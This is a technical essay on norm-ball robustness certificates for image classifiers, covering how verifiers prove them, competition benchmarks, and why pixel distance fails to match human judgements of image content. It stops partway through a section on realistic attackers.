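# Norm-ball robustness as a specification for neural networks, and what it leaves out

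## What a norm-ball robustness certificate says

Neural network verification aims to prove mathematically that a trained network behaves in some desired way on every input in a given range, whereas testing covers only the inputs that somebody thought to try. Programs that attempt these proofs are called verifiers. For image classifiers, they usually try to prove norm-ball robustness, also called local robustness, which means that the network gives the same answer for every input within a small distance of a given example. If the proof succeeds, the verifier returns a guarantee, called a certificate, that the property holds for that network at that example.

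Interest in robustness dates from 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that changes too small for a person to notice could flip the answer of an accurate image classifier. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, treat robustness as the formal specification that follows from this finding, and point out that a network cannot learn it from data alone, because it is a claim about inputs outside the dataset. No one can test for it exhaustively either. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 brightness values. If each value may move up or down by one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255, the number of possible altered versions has 1,466 digits.

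A requirement is an informal statement of what people need a system to do in the world, such as that a car should stop for pedestrians. A specification is a mathematical statement that is meant to capture a requirement and that a verifier can prove or refute. Norm-ball robustness is a specification, but which requirement it captures, and how well, is a separate and harder question.

### Scores, distances and balls

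A classifier is a function *f* that takes a list of numbers and returns one score per class. For the small photograph, the input has 3,072 numbers, and with ten classes the output has ten. The network's answer is the class with the highest score. The margin between that class and another is the difference between their scores, and the answer stays the same as long as every margin stays above zero.

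A norm assigns a size to a vector, so the norm of the difference between two inputs measures how near they are to each other. The two norms that matter most here are the l-infinity norm, which is the largest change in any one coordinate, and the l2 norm, which is the straight-line length. Moving from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.5, 0.3) changes each coordinate by 0.1, so the l-infinity distance is 0.1 and the l2 distance is about 0.141. The choice of norm hardly matters with two coordinates, but it does with 3,072, where shifting every value by the same amount produces an l2 distance about 55 times the l-infinity distance.

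The norm ball of radius ε around an input x₀ is the set of all inputs x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε. In l2 it is round. In l-infinity it is a box, because each coordinate may vary independently by up to ε. Both are examples of a perturbation set, the set of changed inputs over which a network must behave correctly. Perturbation sets can also take other forms, such as all rotations of a photograph by up to five degrees or all paraphrases of a sentence.

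Verifiers take specifications with two parts, which Cordeiro and colleagues write as a precondition P and a postcondition Q. P defines a region of inputs, and Q is the condition the outputs must satisfy there. The verifier must either prove that P(x) implies Q(f(x)) for all x or produce a counterexample, an input that satisfies P but whose output violates Q.

### The property, and two properties it is easily taken for

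In that form norm-ball robustness at x₀ reads:

for all x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε, class(f(x)) = class(f(x₀)).

The precondition is that the input lies in the ball, and the postcondition is that the original class keeps the top score. Cordeiro and colleagues give a version without classes that suits networks that predict quantities, in which the output vector may move by at most some δ. Such a bound can also establish the first version, because the class cannot change if no score moves by more than δ and the top score originally leads by more than 2δ.

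A certificate applies only to the ball around one input x₀. Global robustness is the stronger requirement that *every* pair of inputs within ε of each other receive the same class. No useful classifier satisfies it, because a classifier that gives two different answers in a connected input space has a boundary between them, and inputs on either side of that boundary can be arbitrarily close. Cordeiro and colleagues place global robustness among the hyper-properties, which demand guarantees for any input and not only for inputs close to the data. They mention a weaker variant, confidence-based robustness, that tolerates a change of answer near the decision boundary.

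The formula does not include the true label of x₀, so it also doesn't require the network's answer to be correct, though readers tend to assume this from the word "robust". A network that answers "cat" to everything is robust at every input and every radius, and a verifier will certify a wrong answer as readily as a right one. Researchers therefore usually publish certified accuracy, the share of test examples on which the network is both right and provably robust. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives such figures for six networks trained to be certifiable. One of them correctly classifies 57.19% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and its certified accuracy at l-infinity radius 8/255 is 35.49%. A network of the same design, trained for the smaller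 radius of 2/255, classifies 83.54% correctly and has a certified accuracy of 66.04% at that radius.

### An example small enough to check by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden units. Each unit applies the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero:

- the difference unit computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂);
- the sum unit computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5).

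There are two classes, A and B, and the margin of A over B is

margin = difference unit + 2 × sum unit − 0.5.

At the input (0.6, 0.4) the difference unit outputs 0.2 and the sum unit 0.5, so the margin is 0.2 + 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.7, and the answer is A. Does the answer stay A when each coordinate can change by up to 0.1?

The simplest way to find out is to push intervals through the network instead of single numbers. The input x₁ ranges over [0.5, 0.7] and x₂ over [0.3, 0.5]. The smallest value of x₁ − x₂ is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so the difference unit outputs at least 0. The smallest value of x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 is 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.3. The margin is therefore at least 0 + 2 × 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.1. Because this is above zero, the calculation is a complete proof, and interval bounds certify the answer A at l-infinity radius 0.1.

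The same method fails to certify robustness at radius 0.15, where x₁ ranges over [0.45, 0.75] and x₂ over [0.25, 0.55]. The difference can fall to −0.1, which ReLU turns into 0, and the sum minus 0.5 can fall to 0.2. The lower bound on the margin is therefore 0 + 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1. A negative lower bound could mean that the network changes its answer somewhere in the box, or only that the bound is loose.

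The interval bound is loose here. The difference unit reaches its minimum at inputs such as (0.45, 0.55), while the sum unit reaches its minimum at (0.45, 0.25), and no single input does both. Interval arithmetic adds the two minima anyway because it treats the units as independent, even though both read the same x₁ and x₂. The true minimum of the margin over the box is 0.1, at the corner (0.45, 0.25), where both units output 0.2. So the network is robust at radius 0.15, but interval bounds cannot prove it.

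The margin's true minimum over a box of radius r is 0.7 − 4r (for r up to 0.25), which reaches zero at r = 0.175. The interval bound reaches zero at r = 0.125, so between those radii the property holds but the interval bound cannot prove it. Beyond 0.175 the property is false, and at radius 0.2 the input (0.4, 0.2), with a margin of −0.1, is a counterexample. In l2, the same network's answer at the same input stays the same out to a distance of about 0.22, so a certified radius is meaningful only when its norm is given.

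### Complete and incomplete verifiers

Interval bounds are sound, meaning that when the method returns "robust", the network is robust, but incomplete, meaning that for some questions it returns no verdict. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV*, a study of how researchers benchmark verifiers, uses the words in the same way. A complete verifier eventually settles every question with a proof or a counterexample.

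In the example, the box at radius 0.15 can be split into two cases. Where x₁ ≥ x₂, the difference unit outputs x₁ − x₂, so the margin is 3x₁ + x₂ − 1.5, which is linear and has a minimum of 0.1 over the box. Where x₁ < x₂, the difference unit outputs zero and the margin is 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 1.5. Since x₂ > x₁ ≥ 0.45, this margin is above 0.3. The margin is positive in both cases, which completes the proof. However, each ReLU unit whose input can be positive or negative within the box doubles the number of cases, so thirty such units produce about a billion. Practical verifiers use branch and bound, which computes a quick bound for a case and splits the case further only if that bound doesn't settle whether it is safe.

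Tighter bounds reduce the amount of splitting needed. ReLU(z) is never smaller than z, so the difference unit is never smaller than x₁ − x₂. Substituting that into the margin gives 3x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 again, which has a lower bound of 0.1 over the whole box without any splitting. ReLU(z) is also never smaller than zero, but using zero as the bound gives the useless −0.1 again. In general, any line a·z with a slope a between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound, and a program can search for the slope that works best. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the competition in both 2025 and 2026, uses linear bounds like these, improves them by gradient ascent, and then branches where necessary.

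How much completeness helps depends on the problem, but SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal 2026 entry by Konstantin Kaulen, gives some idea. It looks for a counterexample, then tries linear bounds, and gives up if they do not suffice. In the competition's main track it found 1,007 counterexamples against 1,182 for α,β-CROWN, but completed only 544 proofs against 1,982. It also took part in fewer benchmarks, 17 against 24, so not all of the gap is due to incompleteness. A complete verifier can also take a long time to reach an answer. Ladner and colleagues note that when α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images on each of the six certifiably trained networks, 2,994 of the 60,000 attempts ran out of time, including 14.33% of those on the worst network.

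Randomized smoothing is a different route to a certificate, one that does not look inside the network at all. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter worked out its tight l2 guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). One replaces the classifier f by a smoothed classifier g, whose answer at x is the class that f returns most often when Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ perturbs x. If the top class has probability at least p_A under the noise, and every other class at most p_B, then g keeps its answer within the l2 radius

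R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, R is about 1.16. The certificate belongs to g and not to the original network, and since p_A comes from sampling, it holds with a chosen confidence, say 99.9%, and not with certainty.

### What stands in for the environment

Formal verification is older than neural networks, and its usual question has a part that the formula above seems to lack. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016), write the question as

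S ∥ E ⊨ Φ,

which reads: the system S, running together with its environment E, satisfies the specification Φ. A verifier needs a model of all three. For a self-driving car, S would include the cameras, the network, the controller and the brakes; E the road, the weather and the other people on it; and Φ might be that the car never comes within two metres of a pedestrian. A property of this kind, about a network together with the system it controls as they act on each other over time, is a closed-loop property.

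In this scheme, norm-ball robustness reduces the system S to the network alone, and the property Φ becomes "the class does not change". The norm ball is the environment E. It models a single input to the network, which is one example from a dataset altered by at most ε. It does not model the camera, the weather or any effect of the network's output on its next input.

Such a model could still be a good one, but somebody has to check it against the deployment environment, meaning the physical, human and computing conditions in which people will use the network. One check is whether the ball is a suitable threat model (a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do). It describes an attacker who wants a changed answer and can adjust any input value by up to ε. Another check is coverage, the share of inputs met in use that fall inside the region the certificate is about. The proof includes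 neither check. Readers can easily miss that E is an assumption about the world, because it enters the formula only as an inequality on x.

### How common the property is

Counting competition benchmarks is one way to check the common claim that neural network verification mostly means norm-ball robustness. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists 25 benchmarks, each a set of related problems from one proposer, and includes the proposers' own descriptions of 22. The table sorts them by whether each problem requires the network to give the same answer throughout a norm ball around an example.

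| Benchmark | Inputs that one problem covers | What must hold there | Norm-ball property? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | l-infinity ball of 1/255 around a CIFAR-10 image | same class | yes |
| VGGNet16 | l-infinity changes to anything from one pixel to the whole photograph | same class | yes |
| Traffic signs | l-infinity ball of 1 to 15 around a road-sign image | same class | yes |
| CIFAR100 | surroundings of a test image, norm unstated | same class | yes, by implication |
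| TinyImageNet | surroundings of a test image, norm unstated | same class | yes, by implication |
| CORA | a set of images, norm unstated | no wrong class | yes, by implication |
| Yolo | bounded changes to an image, norm unstated | at least one detection of the same object | yes, by implication |
| Collins RUL CNN | changes of 5–40% to some sensor readings; also shifts and fixed ranges | stable, monotonic or in-range estimate of a part's remaining life | in part |
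| ReluSplitter | regions from four older benchmarks | as in those benchmarks | in part |
| SoundnessBench | synthetic regions, shape unstated | false properties with hidden counterexamples | unclear |
| Dist shift | sheared versions of a digit from a generative model | same class | no |
| safeNLP | box around the numerical encodings of a sentence's variants | same class | no |
| MetaRoom | pixel ranges that a tiny camera movement produces | same class | no |
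| cGAN | small ranges of a requested distance and of noise | generated picture shows roughly that distance | no |
| ml4acopf | altered loads on a power grid | physical constraints hold within tolerance | no |
| NN4Sys | intervals, or pairs of inputs | bounded error, or larger output for larger input | no |
| LinearizeNN | region of an aircraft's taxiing states | output near a linear model | no |
| LSNC-ReLU | ring of a drone's states | stability under control | no |
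| ACAS Xu | ranges of two aircraft's relative position and speed | suitable avoidance advice | no |
| cersyve | a whole bounded state space | safety limits hold and continue to hold | no |
| TLL Verify Bench | a fixed square | output on one side of a random number | no |
| SAT ReLU | encoded truth assignments | formula has no solution | no |
| Collins Aerospace, CCTSDB, MalBeWare | no description | no description | unknown |

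Seven of the 22 described benchmarks are norm-ball properties, four of them only by implication. Two more include some norm-ball properties, and twelve are something else. The count reaches 13 of 25 only if every mixed, unclear and undescribed benchmark is included, so "mostly" is too strong for this competition. Norm-ball robustness is still the most common single kind of property, and six of the eight described benchmarks that consist purely of image classification use it.

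The numbers change very little in the 2026 edition. Of its 30 benchmarks, 23 have descriptions and eight are norm-ball properties. The new norm-ball benchmark is Kaulen's Challenging Certified Training, built from the six networks with the certified accuracies above. This time Ladner and colleagues also give the number of problems in each benchmark, and the eight account for 975 of 3,618, or 27%. safeNLP, which is not one of the eight, lowers that share considerably by supplying 1,080 problems.

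But safeNLP is closely related. It uses the smallest box that contains the encodings of a sentence's variants, rather than the fixed-size cube of an older approach, and requires one answer throughout the box. MetaRoom and Dist shift do the same with other shapes. Including these three with the eight raises the share of problems from 27% to 62%. Most problems therefore follow the template "one example, a region around it, one answer", and the norm ball is the most popular choice of region.

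A competition's benchmarks are also a poor sample of research, because organizers want variety and proposers submit what they think will be interesting. Some proposers describe the wider field as more uniform than the contest. The Dist shift team motivates its benchmark by noting that researchers more commonly investigate norm-bounded changes to perception networks. The cersyve team contrasts its properties, which cover the whole state space, with most existing benchmarks, which cover only small disturbances around data samples or part of the state space. Both teams are offering an alternative and give no figures, but nothing in the count contradicts them.

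### Why it became the default

Writing down a norm-ball property requires a labelled dataset, a norm and a radius. Labelled datasets already exist, the norm takes one line to write, and the radius can be chosen freely. For ACAS Xu, the oldest benchmark in the field, the engineers who designed the collision-avoidance software had to formulate the properties themselves. By contrast, anyone can generate 10,000 norm-ball specifications from 10,000 test images without knowing anything about photographs, and the 60,000 timed attempts with α,β-CROWN used specifications generated this way.

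ε is also convenient because it controls difficulty. If verifiers solve every problem, a proposer can raise it. The ViT benchmark also excludes images where an attack succeeded or where a basic bound already gave a proof. These choices are ideal for comparing algorithms, but they mean that success rates on such benchmarks measure the verifiers and show very little about how robust networks are on ordinary images.

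A more principled defence starts from the argument by Cordeiro and colleagues that a specification should quantify only over inputs the network will receive in operation, since there is no reason to demand any particular behaviour elsewhere. In most applications, no mathematical definition of those inputs exists. The common substitute is to put a small region around each training item and hope that the regions together approximate what the network will receive. On this view, the norm ball is the simplest available substitute for E when E is unknown.

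Then there is the language. VNN-LIB is the standard format in which people hand specifications to verifiers, and it accompanies a second file that holds the network. Its first version consists of assertions about input variables X and output variables Y. For the two-unit network at radius 0.15, with the margin as its only output, the whole specification is:

```
(assert (and (<= 0.45 X0) (<= X0 0.75)))
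(assert (and (<= 0.25 X1) (<= X1 0.55)))
(assert (<= Y0 0.0))
```

The file describes a counterexample, an input in the box whose margin is zero or less. If the verifier shows that none exists, the property holds. The format can express an l-infinity ball, which is a lower and an upper limit on each input, but not an l2 ball, which needs squares, because the language allows only linear arithmetic. Files for images get long (Cordeiro and colleagues mention one of a couple of thousand lines for a single robustness formula), but a short script can write them.

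The first version of the VNN-LIB format could not express some other properties. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) lists these gaps, which include any property of two networks or of one network run twice. This rules out global robustness, which compares two runs. Proposers who needed something the format could not express had to change the network instead. The LinearizeNN team needed a condition linking outputs to inputs, so it added a connection that copies the inputs to the output layer. The power-grid team needed sines and cosines, so it built the physical constraints into the network as extra layers. The NN4Sys team had a tree of small networks with a switch between them, so it trained one larger network to replace the tree. Roy and colleagues object to one such workaround, merging several networks into a single file, because the verifier then no longer checks what is deployed.

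Version 2.0 removes much of this obstacle. It allows a specification to include several networks, copies of the same network, and conditions on hidden units. Unlike its predecessor, it also has a formal grammar and a defined meaning. Four of the five benchmarks new to the competition in 2026 exist only in the new format. Their proposers have not yet published descriptions, but judging by their names, three of the four (a monotonic and an isomorphic variant of ACAS Xu, and a nonlinear adaptive cruise control) concern something other than a ball around an example.

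## Distance in pixels and sameness of content

Most image benchmarks are based on the requirement that a network give the same answer to two pictures of the same thing. Norm-ball robustness replaces "pictures of the same thing" with "pictures a small distance apart". *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) splits the assumption behind this substitution into two claims, that nearness is sufficient (every image in the ball looks to people like the original) and that it is necessary (every image that looks like the original is in the ball). If nearness is not necessary, a certificate leaves out harmless changes. It is worse if nearness is not sufficient, because the specification then requires wrong answers.

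### Harmless changes outside the ball

Suppose a greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels, with brightness running from 0 (black) to 1 (white), has a black left half and a white right half. Moving the edge one pixel to the right turns one column of 28 pixels from white to black. This changes the picture by an l-infinity distance of 1 and an l2 distance of √28, or about 5.3. If the edge stays in place and every pixel changes by 0.1 instead, the l-infinity distance is 0.1 and the l2 distance is 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. Under both norms, the picture with all 784 pixels altered is closer to the original than the picture with the shifted edge.

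A larger l-infinity ball cannot fix this. The shifted image is at distance 1 from the original, and the ball of radius 1 contains every possible image, so a network that is robust over that ball gives every image the same answer.

Engineers who compress and transmit pictures knew about this problem long before anyone attacked a neural network. They usually measure the difference between two pictures by the mean squared error, the average of the squared pixel differences. Two altered versions of a picture with the same mean squared error are equally far from the original in l2. Wang and Bovik (2009), in *Mean Squared Error*, altered a photograph of Einstein in six ways that all had an error between 306 and 313, on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. Making the whole picture slightly brighter hardly harms it, while noise, blur and heavy compression spoil it. Small shifts, a slight zoom and small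 rotations had errors of 577 to 873, though the pictures look almost as good as the original. So in l2 the blurred photograph is closer to the original than the slightly shifted one.

Wang and Bovik also have an example against replacing l2 with another lp norm. They made one version of a picture by adding a constant to every pixel, and another by randomly adding or subtracting the same constant at each pixel. Each pixel changes by the same amount in both versions, so their distances from the original are identical in every lp norm, including l2 and l-infinity. Yet the first version is just a brighter picture, while the second is covered in speckle. An lp norm depends only on the sizes of the pixel differences, so shuffling the pixels of two pictures in the same way destroys the pictures without changing the distance between them.

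Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, tested whether lp norms match human perception. Each of 42 participants strengthened a change to a photograph step by step until it became just noticeable. On a photograph of a cat, one change affected 288 red values scattered at random, and another affected 288 red values around the eyes. At each step, the two changes have the same size in every lp norm. The median participant noticed the change around the eyes at step 37 and the scattered one at step 62. Sen and colleagues also reviewed the reasons given in 32 papers for the choice of distance. By their count, 27 used pixel norms, half of them because other papers did, and none offered evidence that the norm matched human perception.

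Pixel distance still carries some information about which of two pictures looks more like a third. *Structured Uncertainty Similarity Score (SUSS)* (2025) compares image distances on a benchmark of human similarity judgements. PSNR, a rescaled l2 distance, scores 62.9, against 73.9 for people and 68.6 for LPIPS, which uses a neural network's internal features. SSIM, designed by hand to reflect perception, scores only 60.3. A specification needs more than this, because it has to set a boundary and impose a requirement on every image inside it.

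### How large a ball can be

At l-infinity radius 0.5, no classifier can be robust around two images that it labels differently. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a uniform grey image with every pixel at 0.5 is within 0.5 of every image. To be robust around both images, the classifier would have to give the grey image both labels.

The same argument works for any norm. Let a classifier give different labels to x₁ and x₂, and let d be the distance between them. Their midpoint m = (x₁ + x₂)/2 satisfies

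‖m − x₁‖ = ‖m − x₂‖ = d/2,

so at any radius of d/2 or more, m lies in both balls and would need two labels. Robustness around both images therefore requires a radius below half the distance between them. If the two balls have different radii, their sum must be below d, because otherwise some other point on the line between the images lies in both. Better training or a better verifier cannot get around this.

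The limit is a weak safeguard because it depends only on the images that somebody happened to collect. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in 28 by 28 pixels, consists mostly of pixels near black or near white. Two different digits nearly always have a pixel that is white in one and black in the other, so their l-infinity distance is close to 1 and the limit is close to 0.5. A classifier can therefore be robust at radius 0.4. On a pure black-and-white image, it could round each pixel to 0 or 1 first, and no change below 0.5 would have any effect. But a background pixel at 0.4 looks grey to a person, and enough grey pixels in the right places look like a pen stroke.

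### Changes of meaning inside the ball

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, exploited the gap between distance in pixels and sameness of content. They used invariance-based adversarial examples, in which a small change to an image alters the label people would give it but not the network's answer. In an ordinary adversarial example, the network's answer changes although the content stays the same. Some of the same researchers had described the invariance-based kind in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019). If a network is certified to give the same answer throughout a ball, the attacker doesn't need access to the network, only an image in the ball that people label differently.

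Tramèr and colleagues used a program to find such images, starting from 100 MNIST test digits. For each one, the program searched for the nearest training image of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and used it as a guide for altering the original within the permitted radius. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and untouched digits. An alteration counted as a success if at least 70% of them gave the digit the same new label.

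| l-infinity radius | Relabelled, made by program | Relabelled, made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

None of the untouched digits changed label, and all the evaluators agreed on 98 of those 100.

Tramèr and colleagues then tried the altered digits on a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at radius 0.4. On the program's 100 images at that radius, the network gave the original test label 96% of the time, as expected from its certificate, but agreed with the people's labels only 63% of the time. On the hand-made images it agreed with people 12% of the time, about as often as guessing among ten digits would. The network agreed with people only on the images they had not relabelled, which made up the same 63% and 12% of the two sets.

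The proof correctly establishes that the network's answer stays constant, but constancy was the wrong property to require. Each of those wrong answers still counts towards certified accuracy as it is usually calculated.

Undefended networks did better on this test. Among the program's images at radius 0.4 that people had relabelled, an undefended network agreed with the new label 51% of the time, while Binary-ABS, a defence with 60% robust accuracy at that radius by the usual measure, agreed 8% of the time. Tramèr and colleagues also trained networks for a range of radii and found that agreement with people fell as the radius grew. Even networks trained for radii below 0.1 agreed with people less often than an undefended one.

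Tramèr and colleagues use a small model to explain how a network can be this wrong and still score well on test data. Every input has a feature x₁, equal to +½ or −½, whose sign is the true class. It also has a feature x₂, equal to +1 or −1, which is almost unrelated to the class outside the dataset. Suppose that cleaning the dataset happens to leave x₂ in agreement with the class in 99% of the examples. A classifier that reads only the sign of x₂ then scores 99%, and it keeps that score under any l-infinity change of up to 0.99, since no such change can flip that sign. But the true class flips as soon as x₁ changes by more than 0.5. The test set cannot expose the fault, because the training and test data were cleaned in the same way. In MNIST, the number of pixels brighter than one half is a similar feature. It is surely poor evidence in general that a digit is an 8, but in this dataset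 it predicts 8s fairly well, and changes of 0.4 do not disturb it.

MNIST is a toy dataset, and a radius of 0.4 is large, at 102 steps on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only vision task on which anyone had achieved robustness at substantial radii. For larger photographs they rely on examples, including one in which a change of l2 size 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size is invisible. In any dataset with small objects, a small change can alter the content in this way, because painting over a small object takes few pixels.

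Sharif and colleagues included small colour photographs and recruited more people, 399 in total, online. They ran one experiment per norm, each with three groups. The first group labelled unaltered images. The second labelled images altered to fool a network, and the third labelled images altered by about the same distance but designed to fool people as well.

| Images and size of change | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, altered to fool the network | Accuracy, altered to fool people too |
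|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, about 4–5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, l2 distance 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity distance 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

In the first two rows, one kind of change barely affects people's answers, while another kind at the same distance misleads them. The last row is less clear, because at 0.1 even the images meant to fool only the network lowered people's scores by 12 points. The researchers chose the l2 distance of 6 themselves because they found no accepted upper limit in the literature. They concede that fooling people may be impossible at lower thresholds.

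### Converting between norms

Certificates today usually have much smaller radii, but seeing how much smaller requires a way to compare norms. For a change v to n input values,

‖v‖∞ ≤ ‖v‖₂ ≤ √n × ‖v‖∞.

The left inequality is an equality when only one value changes, and the right one when all values change by the same amount. For a colour photograph with 3,072 values, √n is about 55.4, so an l2 ball of radius 0.5 contains an l-infinity ball of radius 0.5/55.4, which is about 0.009, or 2.3/255. An l2 certificate of 0.5 therefore guarantees robustness to changes in all pixels at once only if each value changes by no more than about two brightness steps.

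In the opposite direction, an l-infinity certificate of 8/255 also guarantees only a small l2 radius, 8/255 or about 0.03, because a larger change to a single value leaves the box. The corners of the box are much farther away, at l2 distance 1.74. So neither ball contains the other, and neither certificate is simply stronger.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) describes l-infinity 8/255 as the most common setting for CIFAR images. The l-infinity distance in Sharif and colleagues' experiment was about three times as large, and their l2 distance was twelve times the 0.5 in the example above. The problem might disappear at the smaller radii.

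### Is 8/255 small enough?

A small change in pixels apparently does not always preserve an image's content. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained CIFAR-10 classifiers to resist changes of up to 8/255. Their best classifier was 74% accurate under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, and they extrapolated that accuracy would level off near 90% with bigger networks and more data. They then showed people attacked images that had fooled this classifier. From this small evaluation, they estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, because about a tenth of the attacked images no longer fit their original labels.

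If that is right, a network with perfect robust accuracy at 8/255 would be wrong about those images. The true share could be higher than 10%, because AutoAttack is designed to fool the network, and an attack designed to fool people might find relabelled images in many more of the balls. However, Bartoldson and colleagues attacked a robust network, and earlier work that they cite found that changes made against robust networks fool people more easily than changes made against ordinary ones. The estimate also comes from only one dataset and a handful of observers. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) gives an example from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, in which a change within 8/255 makes a house look like a road.

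The smallest change that matters also varies from picture to picture. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026), one ship could pass for a car at first glance after a change of l2 length 1.12, while one horse is still clearly a horse after a change of 1.2, so no single radius is right for both.

### False positives from a verifier

A mismatch between distance and content also affects the counterexamples that verifiers return. Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, call a counterexample a false positive if an expert would accept the network's new label for the altered image. One of their MNIST digits is labelled 0 but also resembles a 6. α,β-CROWN found a nearby image that the network classifies as a 6 and reported a violation, although few people would consider the new label an error. Cullen, Montague and colleagues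 (2025), in *Position*, similarly argue that a certificate's radius may measure the distance to a genuine boundary between classes rather than to an attack.

Experts cannot review thousands of counterexamples, so Afzal and colleagues used a panel of other networks, nine for MNIST and thirteen for CIFAR-10. A label was acceptable if roughly 30% of the panel chose it. For one MNIST network at l-infinity radius 0.03, the panel marked 48 of 695 counterexamples as false positives, or 6.9%. For one CIFAR-10 network, it marked 12 of 615, or about 2%. Afzal and colleagues then checked both sets by eye, adding some false positives and removing others. Their corrected counts were 79 for MNIST, or 11.4% (the paper prints 12.86%), and 35 for CIFAR-10, or 5.7%.

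Afzal and colleagues also tried a looser specification, under which the network may give any label that the panel accepts for the original image. On the same MNIST network, the share of false positives fell to about 3%, but the number of images with a completed proof rose only from 294 to 307, out of 993. For most of the rest, the verifier found another counterexample with a label that the panel did not accept. Afzal and colleagues conclude that the standard property can stop verifiers from certifying a trustworthy network. It can, but this rarely happened in their experiment, because the networks were fragile and ambiguous digits caused only a small part of the failures. At radii this small, a counterexample usually indicates a real fault in the network.

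### What a smaller radius costs

The natural response is to shrink the ball. If ε is small enough, no change inside the ball alters the content, and a network that still changes its output has a real fault. *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training, for example, uses an ε of 8/255 on most datasets but 3/255 on one set of greyscale medical images, partly to avoid accidentally changing the true labels.

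The reply is reasonable, because it makes norm-ball robustness close to a minimum condition that a sensible network should meet on any image that isn't already ambiguous. But it also gives up most of what people hoped to get from a certificate, because every reduction of the radius pushes more harmless changes outside the ball. Tramèr and colleagues state the dilemma in general form. Let ε* be the distance from an image to the nearest image that people would label differently. Under any norm that does not match human judgement, there are images with the *same* content further away than ε*. A network can be robust at any radius up to ε* and still get those images wrong, while to be robust at a larger radius it must give at least one wrong answer inside the ball.

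Sharif and colleagues cite two small colour photographs that other researchers had slightly rotated and shifted, which put them at l2 distances of at least 15.8 from the originals. In their own experiment, people's accuracy on some images fell to 57% at a distance of only 6. An l2 ball around an original photograph therefore cannot include the rotated and shifted version without also including many images that show something else.

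The radius has to be smaller still if nobody is to notice the change. In the human trials of *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), people recognized altered images as altered more than half the time from 4/255 upwards, and over 80% of the time at 8/255. Whether people notice matters only if an attacker needs to stay hidden, which Gilmer and colleagues questioned in 2018. A specification about classes should depend on whether people would change the label.

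One could also keep the ball but replace the norm with a distance that matches human judgments of similarity. Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfect distance of this kind is as hard to construct as a perfect classifier. Suppose a distance places every image nearer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. Then one labelled example per class is enough to classify every image by its nearest example, without a neural network.

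Imperfect distances are easier to find, but they have faults too. Sharif and colleagues found that SSIM gives a slightly rotated or shifted horse a similarity score of only 0.36 out of 1 with the original, but gives 0.95 to two portraits in which they had swapped one person's face for another's. They also suggest giving each image its own radius, which would solve the problem for the ship and the horse. But without an automatic way to set the radii, a person may have to look at every image.

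## What real attackers can do

Even if a norm matched human judgement perfectly, a certificate would protect a deployed network only against attackers who stayed inside the ball. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for such attackers. They found well over fifty papers that proposed defences under nearly the same rules, but no realistic attack that required those rules.

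### The attacker that a norm ball describes

Under the norm-ball rules, the attacker receives a correctly classified image x, drawn at random from the same source as the test data. The attacker adds a change δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and wins if the network's answer is now wrong. In some papers the attack is targeted, meaning that the attacker wins only if the network gives one particular wrong answer. The attacker can't choose x or ask for a different image.

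A norm-ball specification limits how far an attacker can change an input, but not what the attacker knows. A certificate covers every input in the ball, so it holds even against someone who has the network's weights and unlimited computing power. But nobody enforces the limit on changes to the input. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2022) describes the attacker's budget as "self-imposed" in its statement of the problem.

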